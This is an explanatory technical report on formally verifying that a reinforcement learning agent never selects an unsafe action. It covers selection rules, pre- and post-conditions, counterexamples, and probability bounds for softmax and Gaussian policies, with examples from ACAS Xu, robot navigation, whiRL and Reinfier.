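# Verifying that a reinforcement learning agent never selects an unsafe action

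## What does it mean that an agent never selects an unsafe action?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by interacting with an environment. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have applied the method to robots, cars and energy systems, where a single bad decision can injure someone. Testing helps, but it covers only the situations that the testers tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the agent's decision meets a stated condition in every situation within a specified range. The condition often forbids an action. For example, a robot facing a wall must never select "drive forward". Proving this requires definitions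 of both "never" and "select".

### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

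R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t. Safety enters this sum only as far as the designers have built it into the reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy contains a neural network, which takes a list of numbers describing the state and computes another list of numbers.

The meaning of the second list depends on the kind of agent. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) sorts the algorithms largely into two families, value-based and policy-gradient. A value-based agent's network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) explains that an agent with the optimal Q-value for every state and action can follow an optimal policy by taking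 the highest-valued action in each state.

A policy-gradient agent's network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over actions rather than Q-values, and training adjusts that distribution directly. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the algorithm REINFORCE as a widely used example, in which the size of each adjustment depends on the reward that followed the action. The approach also works for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which have too many options to list a Q-value for each. Many algorithms train a policy network and a value network together. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for instance, has an "actor" that outputs the distribution and a "critic" that estimates values. Only the actor chooses actions, so a proof about the agent's choices needs to cover only the actor.

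### From the network's output to the executed action

Take a small robot with an obstacle directly ahead and three actions: forward, left and right. Forward is unsafe. The network receives the sensor readings and outputs 1, 3 and 2, in that order. (The numbers come from a worked example by Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, a doctoral thesis.)

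These numbers are not yet a decision. A last step, the selection rule, turns them into one action, and the same three numbers can lead to different actions under different rules. Suppose they are Q-values. The robot takes the highest and turns left. Now suppose they are logits, the raw scores that a policy-gradient agent converts into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of action i = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + exp(y₃))

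The exponentials of 1, 3 and 2 are about 2.72, 20.09 and 7.39, which sum to 30.19. Dividing each by the sum gives forward a probability of about 0.09, left 0.67 and right 0.24. If the robot always takes the most probable action (the greedy action), it still turns left. If it draws its action at random from the distribution, it drives forward in about 9% of such decisions.

Choosing the action with the highest score is only a convention. ACAS Xu, one of the first systems verified in this way, advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its lowest score marks the best advisory (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*). Under that convention, outputs of 1, 3 and 2 would send the robot forward.

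The action that the robot executes can also differ from the one it selected. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a controller fault model, which gives the sequences of actions that may result from each selected action, with their probabilities. An action might fail to run with probability p, leaving the state unchanged, or it might "stick" and run twice, so a robot that correctly selects left may not turn at all or may turn too far. A shield, a component that replaces or blocks an unsafe action before execution, can also keep the robot from driving forward when its policy selected that action. So a proof about selected actions does not automatically hold for executed ones, and a robot can behave safely even though its policy alone would fail the check.

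### The claim and its counterexamples

Write f for the network, σ for the selection rule, X for the set of inputs under consideration, and U(x) for the set of actions that are unsafe at input x. The basic claim is:

for every x in X, the selected action σ(f(x)) is not in U(x).

The unsafe set depends on x because moving forward is dangerous in front of a wall but harmless in an empty corridor. Engineers usually write a separate property for each kind of dangerous situation, with one fixed action to avoid in each.

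The tools for proving such claims come from neural network verification, which also covers image classifiers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the general problem as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X (the pre-condition), then the output f(x) lies in a set Y (the post-condition). For a classifier, X might contain all images within a small distance of a given photograph, and Y all outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses the same implication for reinforcement learning, with the agent's network in place of the classifier. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) is the current overview of this work.

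The safety claim is about an action, but the implication is about a list of numbers. To connect the two, someone has to choose Y so that the selection rule picks a safe action for any output in Y, and this choice is only right for that selection rule. For the robot that takes the highest-scoring action, Y can be the set of outputs in which left or right scores higher than forward.

An early example from ACAS Xu uses the same translation with the sign reversed, because the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists the property that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be minimal when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. In other words, the system must never advise the pilotless aircraft that there is no conflict while another aircraft approaches head-on.

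The pre-condition is typically a box, with one interval for each input. In Marzari's example, the robot has five lidar readings (distances measured by laser, scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and each interval is 0.05 wide. The two beams on one side and the outermost beam on the other report free space, with values of 0.65 or more. The middle reading, at most 0.05, indicates an obstacle ahead. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) explains that such a threshold comes from earlier work, which used the robot's maximum speed to calculate the distance it needs to avoid a collision. The remaining beam, next to the middle one, also reads very close (between 0.02 and 0.07), but the property forbids only the forward action. "Unsafe" means whatever the designers wrote into U(x), so a proof does not rule out dangers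 they omitted.

A counterexample is an input that satisfies the pre-condition but whose output violates the post-condition. One counterexample refutes the claim, however many other inputs are safe. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example. Let f(x) = x, let the pre-condition be that x lies within 0.1 of 1, and let the post-condition be that the output is at least 1. The input 0.99 satisfies the pre-condition, but its output is also 0.99, which is less than 1, so the property is false. For the robot, an input in the box with outputs 4, 2 and 3 would be a counterexample, because forward would have the highest score.

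Verifiers often search directly for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies the pre-condition but whose output violates the post-condition. As a result, notation is inconsistent, and some papers use Y for the unsafe outputs while others use it for the safe ones. The survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini uses both conventions, with unsafe outputs in its definitions and the safe condition in its first example. In this report, the post-condition always states the safe behaviour.

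Experiments on robotic colonoscopy give some idea of how much a proof attempt can reveal that ordinary evaluation misses. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari, Pore and colleagues (2023) trained agents in simulation to steer a camera capsule through a colon. The network receives sixteen brightness values, a 4 × 4 summary of the camera image. A very bright edge means that the wall is close on that side, so the researchers wrote four properties, one for each direction, that forbid steering towards a very bright edge. The researchers left the agent free to choose among the remaining actions so that it could still find good routes of its own.

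In Marzari's thesis, the trained agents reached the end of every simulated colon. They earned a reward of 10 for reaching the end and a penalty of 0.01 for touching the wall. The researchers then ran a verifier on 300 agents trained with standard PPO, and all of them violated the property for a bright upper edge. Of another 300, trained with an added limit on contact with the wall, three satisfied all four properties. In one case, a change of 0.18 in a single brightness value made the difference between a safe choice and an unsafe one. Marzari suggests that the agents may rarely have seen such images during training. That would explain the failures, but it also limits what we can conclude from them, because a counterexample shows that the box contains a bad input, not how often the agent would encounter it.

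A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may return "unknown". Definitions of the two terms vary slightly, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the answer "holds" and call a verifier incomplete if it wrongly reports a violation, which can happen when it overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. The difference rarely matters for a safety claim, because anyone can test a reported counterexample by running the network on it. Nobody can test a proof that way, so a safety claim needs soundness in the narrower sense.

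### Four readings of "never"

Even with X, U and the selection rule settled, "the robot never drives forward" can mean at least four things.

The weakest reading requires only that, for every x in X, the greedy action (the one with the highest score or probability) is not in U(x). With outputs of 1, 3 and 2, the robot passes at that input, whether the numbers are Q-values or logits.

A much stricter reading is that the policy gives unsafe actions no chance at all. With π(u | x) for the probability that the policy selects action u at input x, the condition is

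π(u | x) = 0 for every x in X and every u in U(x).

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the support of a distribution as the set of outcomes with positive probability. An agent never selects an unsafe action if the support of its action distribution contains no unsafe actions. The robot that samples from its softmax distribution fails this requirement because the unsafe action, forward, has a probability of 0.09.

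Between these two lies a version with a tolerance δ, under which the total probability of all unsafe actions may be at most δ in each decision:

Σ π(u | x) ≤ δ for every x in X, where the sum runs over all u in U(x).

At the input in the example, the sampling robot passes with δ = 0.1 and fails with δ = 0.05. Setting δ to zero gives the strict reading. For a policy that always takes the greedy action, all of these conditions are equivalent as long as δ is below 1, because each action has a probability of 0 or 1. This is probably why work on value-based agents, which normally take the highest-valued action, seldom needs to specify which reading it uses. For a policy that samples, whether the claim is true depends on the reading.

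The tolerance δ is easy to confuse with the violation rate, which *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari, Farinelli and Amato, 2023) defines as the share of the pre-condition, measured by size, on which the post-condition fails. The violation rate is a fraction of inputs, whereas δ limits the probability of unsafe actions at each input. A greedy robot with a violation rate of 1% always drives forward on 1% of the box and never does on the rest. A sampling robot that drives forward with probability 1% at every input has a violation rate of zero under the usual greedy check, because forward never has the highest score, even though the robot could drive forward at any input in the box.

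The fourth reading concerns a whole run. In Bacci and Parker's 2022 paper, a policy is safe if, from every state in a chosen starting set, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps is at most a threshold p. The 2026 survey gives a version without probabilities, in which no run from the starting set may reach an unsafe state. Both definitions concern the states the agent reaches, while the other three readings concern the actions it selects. Neither kind of safety implies the other. For example, a robot can avoid every forbidden action and still turn into a dead end where another vehicle hits it.

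What the survey calls multi-step verification covers a whole run and requires a model of how the environment responds to each action. Step-wise verification examines single decisions and requires no such model. According to the survey, it also has the most mature tools, and its standard example for the robot is the greedy check, which requires left or right to score higher than forward.

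## How is the check written for a value-based agent?

A greedy value-based agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so the post-condition has to compare the outputs with one another. The robot that turns left when its outputs for forward, left and right are 1, 3 and 2 would also turn left at 101, 103 and 102. The post-condition covers only the greedy action. An agent with epsilon-greedy selection, which takes a random action with a small probability, can pass the check and still drive forward.

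### Why a bound on one output is not enough

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) reports that earlier verification tools mostly checked whether a single output stays within a fixed interval. That works for a quantity with its own limit, such as a motor's speed, but not for a choice between actions. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so a "clear of conflict" score of 1400 satisfies the property but still loses to a turn that scores 1000. *Reluplex* reports proofs of this bound for 41 of the 45 networks and timeouts on the other four. The proofs do not establish which advisory those 41 networks would give.

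Bounds on all the outputs can also fail to settle which action scores higher. Suppose forward always scores between a and b, and left always scores between c and d. If b is less than c, left is always higher. If the intervals overlap, they don't show whether one action always scores higher, even when the bounds are exact. For example, let the input x range from 0 to 1, with left = x and forward = x − 0.1. Left ranges from 0 to 1 and forward from −0.1 to 0.9, so the intervals overlap almost completely, yet left is higher by 0.1 at every input. The intervals don't show which scores occur at the same input. To address this, ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues built, splits the input region into small pieces and compares the intervals in each piece.

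### "Always" and "never"

Write Q(x, a) for the network's score for action a at input x. Most properties of a greedy agent take one of two forms. "Always choose a" means that a beats every other action:

for every x in X and every action b other than a, Q(x, a) > Q(x, b).

"Never choose u" means that at least one action beats u:

for every x in X, there is an action b with Q(x, b) > Q(x, u).

For the robot, "never forward" becomes max(left, right) > forward. This is a much weaker requirement than "always left", and it lets the robot take whichever turn suits its route. With only two actions, ruling out one is the same as requiring the other. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a drone that can turn right or left, where left must score higher than right when an obstacle is within 0.07 metres on the right and the other directions are clear. They use the term "safe-decision properties"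 for properties that require one named output to exceed another.

If several actions are unsafe, the best safe action has to beat the best unsafe one:

for every x in X, the highest Q-value among safe actions > the highest Q-value among unsafe actions.

Engineers can also check "never u" separately for each unsafe action u, and the result is the same. If every unsafe action scores lower than some other action, then so does the highest-scoring unsafe action. The action that scores above it must be safe, so a safe action scores higher than every unsafe one.

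Two ACAS Xu properties show how the check works with a set of unsafe actions. The first forbids strong left and strong right turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. The second covers a narrower range of encounters in which the previous advisory was "weak left". It allows only "weak left" and "clear of conflict", so the other three advisories are unsafe. *Reluplex* timed out on the first property and found a counterexample to the second. If only one action is safe, the condition is that the agent always chooses it.

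### One better action everywhere, or a different one in each state

The order of "for every x" and "there is an action b" is easy to get wrong. Let x range from 0 to 1, and let the robot's scores be

forward = 0.4, left = x, right = 1 − x.

The larger of x and 1 − x is always at least 0.5, so forward is never the greedy action. But left does not beat forward when x is 0.4 or less, and right does not beat forward when x is 0.6 or more. An engineer who checked "left always beats forward" and "right always beats forward" separately would get two counterexamples and might wrongly conclude that the robot is unsafe.

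The correct condition allows the action b that has a higher value than the unsafe action u to change with the state x. The stronger condition, that a single b has a higher value than u at every x, is a useful shortcut because it needs only one comparison. If it holds, the agent never chooses u, but if it fails, the agent may or may not choose u at some x.

### From the property to the solver

Solvers generally search for a counterexample, so the engineer gives them the negation of the property, as Amir, Schapira and Katz explain in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

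For the robot, the property is

for every x in X: left > forward or right > forward.

Its negation is

for some x in X: left ≤ forward and right ≤ forward.

The negation joins the two linear inequalities with "and" instead of "or", so one query containing both is enough. "Always left" requires left > forward and left > right, so its negation is left ≤ forward or left ≤ right. The engineer can split this into two queries, and the property holds only if neither has a solution. In general, with n actions, "never u" needs one query with n − 1 inequalities, while "always a" needs n − 1 queries with one inequality each. A set of k unsafe actions needs k queries, each of which checks whether some input makes one unsafe action score at least as high as all n − k safe ones.

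Some tools accept only bounds on individual outputs. For these, the engineer can add a final linear layer that computes score differences:

d₁ = left − forward, d₂ = right − forward.

For outputs of 1, 3 and 2, the differences are 2 and 1. "Left beats forward" is now a bound on one output, d₁ > 0. The network's last layer is normally linear too, so the two layers can be merged, which tightens the bounds. In the earlier example with left = x and forward = x − 0.1, the x terms cancel and the difference is exactly 0.1, so there is no overlap to resolve.

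"Never forward" needs one more step, because only the larger of d₁ and d₂ has to be positive. A ReLU, the standard network component that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, can compute the larger one:

max(d₁, d₂) = d₁ + ReLU(d₂ − d₁).

Corsi and colleagues object that adapting the interval form to decisions in this way requires modifying the network by hand and adds work for the verifier. This does make the method less convenient, but the result is equally valid because the modified network makes exactly the same comparisons as the original.

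### Ties

Suppose forward and left both score 3 and right scores 2. The robot's choice then depends on how its software breaks ties. NumPy's argmax function, for instance, returns the first tied action, here forward. If the post-condition uses a strict inequality (>), the tie counts as a violation, so a proof holds under any tie-breaking rule.

If the property used ≥ instead, a tie would pass. A network that outputs 0 for all three actions would then satisfy "never forward", "never left" and "never right" at once, even though the robot must do one of them. With >, the network fails all three. A strict property also suits the solvers, because the negation of > is ≤, and linear programming works with non-strict inequalities. *SpecRepair* (2021) uses a strict inequality in the ACAS Xu property for a head-on encounter, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be greater than the lowest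 of the other scores.

Near-ties are also a practical problem, because solvers round numbers. The *Reluplex* implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, and its developers acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Engineers can allow for these errors by requiring a margin, for example that some action's value exceeds forward's by at least 0.01.

### Networks that select the lowest score

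For networks such as those of ACAS Xu, every comparison changes direction and every maximum becomes a minimum.

| Claim | Highest score wins | Lowest score wins | ACAS Xu example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | a > max of the others | a < min of the others | "Strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left |
| Never u | max of the others > u | min of the others < u | No "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is directly ahead and moving away |
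| Never any of U | max of the safe > max of U | min of the safe < min of U | No strong turn when vertical separation is large |

Multiplying all the outputs by −1 has the same effect and lets the engineer use the ordinary forms.

The second ACAS Xu property states that the score for "clear of conflict" is never maximal when the other aircraft is far away and slow. As *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) explains, the maximal score under this convention marks the least advised action. The property therefore only prevents "clear of conflict" from being ranked last, though a reader used to Q-values might think it forbids the advisory. A network could satisfy the property and still advise a strong turn to avoid a distant aircraft. *SpecRepair* writes the property with ≤, so even a tie for last place passes.

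*Reluplex* found counterexamples in 35 of the networks tested on this property. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the other aircraft is far away. The property did not accurately describe what the designers wanted.

### Words that change meaning between tools

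In most of this literature, including *Reluplex* and the work of Amir and colleagues, SAT (satisfiable) means that the solver found a counterexample and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds. Corsi and colleagues reverse the terms, so that SAT means the property holds. Reading results from one paper under the other convention would make every proof look like a violation.

The letters P and Q are also used inconsistently. In Amir and colleagues' account of a query, P is the pre-condition and Q is the negation of the desired behaviour. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) also use P and Q in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, but their Q is the desired behaviour itself. Their tool, Reinfier, avoids the SAT problem by reporting "Proven" or "Falsified".

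The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues uses Y in two ways, with a similar effect. Under its first definition, a violation occurs if any input produces an output in Y, but its robot example uses Y for the safe condition. Under that definition, the robot would commit a violation whenever it correctly turned away from the wall.

Under the survey's second definition, a violation occurs only when all the reachable outputs lie inside the unsafe set. A network that drives forward at half the inputs in the box would not meet that definition, although it breaks the property. To prove safety, a verifier has to show that no reachable output is unsafe. An unfamiliar tool is worth testing first on a tiny network with a known answer, such as one that always outputs 1, 3 and 2.

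### Properties that fix the action

whiRL is a tool for verifying reinforcement learning agents, and its developers have applied it mainly to computer networks and related systems. Its properties typically name a situation and an action that the agent should or should not take. Amir and colleagues used version 2.0 on Pensieve, an agent that chooses among six resolutions for the next piece of a streamed video. Under poor network conditions, the agent should lower the resolution. The formal version requires the highest score among the first five resolutions to exceed the score of the sixth, which is "never choose the highest resolution". whiRL proved it in about 20 minutes, under realistic assumptions about download times. But the formula is weaker than the description, because an agent that chose the second-highest resolution in the same conditions would also pass.

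The same researchers studied DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. At each step it can schedule one of five jobs or wait. Its outputs are probabilities rather than Q-values, but the check compares them in the same way. An earlier version of whiRL had proved that when all resources are free and the queue is full of small jobs, DeepRM never gives "wait" the highest probability, which looks like evidence of good scheduling.

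Version 2.0 then proved the stronger property that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, scheduling the second job scores higher than waiting, however busy the machines are. This is the shortcut described above, in which one action beats the forbidden one at every input, and it implies the earlier result. It also implies that DeepRM does not score waiting highest even when no resources are free. The agent passed the original check because training had biased it towards the second job, and the check could not distinguish that bias from good scheduling.

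### Properties that compare two states

In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) criticise whiRL and similar tools for checking only "point properties", which fix both the input and the action. They argue that engineers have to choose each point themselves and that the points cover little of the input space. The criticism is somewhat overstated for whiRL 2.0, since the DeepRM proof covers every level of resource use, but the engineer must still name the action in advance.

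Their alternative is the symbolic property, which compares the agent's choice at one input with its choice at a nearby input:

for every x in X and every allowed change s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here π(x) is the action chosen at x, written as a number (such as a resolution level), f measures the difference between two actions, and d is a tolerance. If f is the absolute difference, the property expresses robustness: a small change in the measurements must not change the action by more than d. If f is π(x) − π(x + s) and s increases one input, the property expresses monotonicity. For example, Pensieve should not lower the resolution when the network gets faster. (The paper's own formula for an increasing relationship subtracts in the opposite order, which would limit rises instead of falls.)

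The difficulty is that neither action is known in advance. In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023), the researchers encoded the choice of the highest score directly. Each action i has score yᵢ, between −M and M, and a switch qᵢ that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one switch is on, and a variable m satisfies

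m ≥ yᵢ and m ≤ yᵢ + 2M(1 − qᵢ) for every i.

If a switch is off, its second inequality is too loose to have any effect. If it is on, the two inequalities force m to equal the score of the switch's action, and since m is at least as large as every score, that action must have the highest score. The researchers used Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver, because the available interfaces of specialised neural network verifiers did not support the switches.

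One test of the method used CMARS, an agent that divides up to 30 units of radio capacity among groups of mobile network users. The solver found an input at which changing the measurements by 0.0001, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed the allocation by 16 units. A check that forbids one fixed action in one situation would have little chance of finding this.

The 2026 paper removes the switches by listing every pair of actions that would break the property. Suppose Pensieve may change its choice by at most two levels. If it chooses 1440p at the first input, then 480p, 360p and 240p are invalid at the second. With six resolutions there are 12 invalid ordered pairs, and each pair gets its own query. The query searches for two related inputs such that the network scores the pair's first action highest at the first input and its second action highest at the second. The property fails if and only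 if at least one query has a solution. The inequalities are non-strict, so a tie can count as a violation. Such comparisons need queries that involve several networks or several applications of one network, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the new version of a standard language for verification queries, supports both.

Checking a symbolic property such as robustness or monotonicity does not replace checking that the agent never selects the unsafe action u. Zangooei and colleagues note that an agent that always takes the same action can satisfy both properties. For example, a robot that always drives forward is perfectly robust in this sense, even when driving forward is unsafe.

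### A ranking is not an estimate of danger

Q-values estimate future reward, and a robot can pass the check even if its network has not learned that an unsafe action is dangerous. If left scores 3 and forward scores 2.9, the robot passes, although the network predicts almost the same reward for driving into the wall as for avoiding it. The estimate for forward might be badly wrong, or it might be accurate for a reward that hardly penalises collisions. In either case, the gap of 0.1 does not measure how dangerous the wall is.

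This matters when something prevents the robot from taking its first choice. Suppose right scores 1 in the same state, and an action mask (a rule that removes certain actions before the agent selects) rules out left for some other reason. Forward is now the highest-scoring action available. "Never forward" held when all the actions were available, but it didn't limit which action came second. To guarantee a safe choice whenever a safe action remains, the engineer has to prove the stronger condition that every safe action scores higher than every unsafe one.

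## How is the check written for a policy-gradient agent?

A policy-gradient agent can act deterministically, by taking the most probable action or the mean of its distribution, or it can draw an action at random from that distribution. The two rules need different post-conditions. When the actions are separate, such as forward, left and right, the deterministic check is the same ranking condition as for a value-based agent. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the post-condition is a limit on its value.

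### Softmax keeps the order of the logits

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, because the exponential function is increasing and softmax divides every exponential by the same sum. So the action with the highest logit is also the most probable, and "u is never the greedy action" means that at every input some other action has a higher logit than u.

Engineers can therefore remove the softmax and verify the network up to its logits. This makes verification easier because many tools assume a piecewise-linear network. Marzari and colleagues point out, in a discussion of transformers, that softmax violates this assumption. The rules for ties and for sets of unsafe actions are the same as for Q-values.

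The check applies to the actor, the network that chooses the agent's actions. A PPO critic outputs a single value for the whole state, so it has no ranking of actions to verify. In some algorithms for continuous actions, the critic does score individual actions, but proving that it scores safe actions higher would not prove that the agent is safe, because the actor may not choose the action that the critic scores highest.

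*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied the same ranking check to value-based and policy-gradient agents. The researchers trained 780 agents to drive a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. They trained 260 with DDQN, a value-based algorithm, and 260 each with the policy-gradient algorithms REINFORCE and PPO. The REINFORCE and PPO agents sampled their actions during training, but the researchers treated them as deterministic for the check. One property forbids driving forward when an obstacle is at most 18.5 cm ahead and every other direction is clear for at least 20 cm. All the agents had reached a success rate of at least 96% in training, but the verifier found violations in 248 of the DDQN agents, 254 of the REINFORCE agents and 197 of the PPO agents.

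These counts leave out narrow violations. The three algorithms produce outputs on different scales, so the researchers counted a violation only if forward's output exceeded every other output by more than a set margin: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for REINFORCE and 4.821 for PPO. Each margin is the 75th percentile of the gap between the two highest outputs in about 4,000 decisions. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but it weakens the proofs. Proving that forward is never the greedy action requires a margin of zero, so the 63 PPO agents that passed might still drive forward at the obstacle when forward's output is highest by no more than 4.821.

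For a softmax policy, the margin between logits implies a minimum probability for the top action. If forward's logit is 4.821 above each of the other two, the policy chooses forward with a probability of at least 98%. With a margin of 1.904, the probability is at least 77%. An agent that samples its actions would therefore usually drive forward at these counterexamples too. Amir and colleagues caution that for stochastic policies their method detects only whether a violation may occur, not how likely it is. The margin gives the probability of an action at one input, but not the chance that the robot encounters that input.

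### Limiting the probability of an unsafe action

If the agent will sample its actions in use, the designer may want to prove that the probability of u is at most δ. Let k be the number of actions, let y(x, a) be the logit of action a at input x, and let g(b) = y(x, b) − y(x, u) be the lead of action b over the unsafe action. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(y(x, u)) gives

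π(u | x) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(g(b))), where the sum runs over every action b other than u.

This is at most δ exactly when

Σ exp(g(b)) ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

The exponentials make this condition nonlinear, but two linear tests come close to it. Every term in the sum is positive, so one large term is enough. This gives a sufficient test:

if some lead g(b) is at least ln((1 − δ) / δ), then π(u | x) ≤ δ.

The sum also has only k − 1 terms, none larger than the term for the largest lead. This gives a necessary test:

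if π(u | x) ≤ δ, then the largest lead is at least ln((1 − δ) / ((k − 1)δ)).

For δ = 0.01 and three actions, the two thresholds are about 4.60 and 3.90. If either left or right is ahead of forward by at least 4.60, forward has a probability of at most 1%. If neither is ahead by 3.90, forward's probability is above 1%. If the larger lead is between the thresholds, the result also depends on the other action's lead. For example, forward passes with a probability of 0.9% when left and right both lead it by 4, but fails with a probability of 1.8% when left leads by 4 and right is level with forward.

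The distance between the thresholds is ln(k − 1), so it grows with the number of actions. It is about 0.69 for three actions and 1.61 for six. With two actions the thresholds coincide, and the linear test is exact.

The sufficient test is just the ranking condition with a margin, so any verifier that handles the greedy check can handle it as well. For the robot, the query is

for some x in X: left − forward < 4.60 and right − forward < 4.60.

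If the query has no solution, forward's probability is at most 1% throughout the region. If the solver finds an input, the engineer can run the network on it and compute the actual probability. If that probability is above 1%, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the linear test was too strict at that input, and dividing the region into smaller boxes will not help, because the test would still fail there.

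A second sufficient test removes some of these false alarms. The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average exponent, so forward's probability is also at most 1% if the average lead of the other two actions is at least 3.90. The case in which both turns lead by 4 passes this test. The engineer can add "the average lead is below 3.90" as a third inequality to the query, which remains a single linear query. To get closer to the exact condition, the verifier has to bound the softmax function itself over the region. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives suitable bounds.

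Sets of unsafe actions need more care than in the greedy case. There, checking each unsafe action separately gives the same result as checking them together. Probabilities add up, however, so two unsafe actions that each pass at 1% can have a total probability of 2%. With m unsafe actions, a sufficient condition for keeping the total at or below δ is that

the highest safe logit exceeds the highest unsafe logit by at least ln(m(1 − δ) / δ).

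For two unsafe actions and δ = 0.01, the required lead rises from 4.60 to 5.29.

If "never" means a probability of exactly zero, no finite logits can achieve it, because softmax gives every action a positive probability. The required lead also grows without limit as δ shrinks. It is about 4.6 for a δ of one in a hundred, 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. A designer who wants exactly zero has to change the selection rule, for example with an action mask that sets the logit of the unsafe action u to minus infinity.

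### Limits on continuous actions

A robot that outputs a speed or a steering angle has no list of actions to rank. The post-condition sets bounds on the output instead. For example, the commanded speed v might have to stay low near a wall:

for every x in X, v(x) ≤ 0.2.

A policy-gradient agent outputs the action itself, so the check should bound that output. Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to encode a range with an extra layer. For example, to prove that an output y always lies between 4 and 6, add a layer that computes y − 4 and 6 − y. The property holds if neither value is ever negative. A search for counterexamples needs two queries, one for each end of the range.

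The unsafe actions may also lie in the middle of the range. Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and an obstacle makes every value between −0.3 and 0.3 unsafe. The output is safe if it is at most −0.3 or at least 0.3. The negation of this condition, that the output lies strictly between −0.3 and 0.3, needs only one query.

A numerical limit can also be used to measure how close an agent is to passing. Yang and colleagues built a search into Reinfier that repeats the check with different limits until it finds where the result changes from "Proven" to "Falsified". In their example, the output should be positive whenever the input is positive. At first, the strictest property they can prove is that the output stays above −5. After further training, they can prove that it stays above −2, so the agent is closer to satisfying the original property but still fails it.

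### Deterministic and Gaussian actors

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3 train an actor whose output is the action itself. A proof about the output is then a proof about the selected action, as long as nothing adds noise to it. (Both algorithms normally add noise during training.)

PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) usually handle continuous actions with a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(x). The standard deviation σ, which sets how widely the actions spread, may be a second output or a separate number. Checks of such agents usually cover only the mean, which matches how the agents are often run after training. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) describes a PPO actor that samples around the mean in training but uses only the mean afterwards. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning*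 (2026) also reports its results with the mean action, so its PPO controller is a deterministic function of the state.

If the agent samples its actions, keeping the mean within a limit does not guarantee that every action stays within it. Suppose the speed limit is 1.0 and the robot samples its speed from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean passes the check, but the limit is only two standard deviations above it, so the robot would break the limit in about 2.3% of its decisions.

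To keep the probability of exceeding a limit L at or below δ, the post-condition must include the spread:

μ(x) + zσ ≤ L,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a probability of δ in the upper tail. For δ = 0.01, z is about 2.33. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.8 + 0.233 = 1.033, so the property fails. With the same spread, the mean would have to be at most about 0.767.

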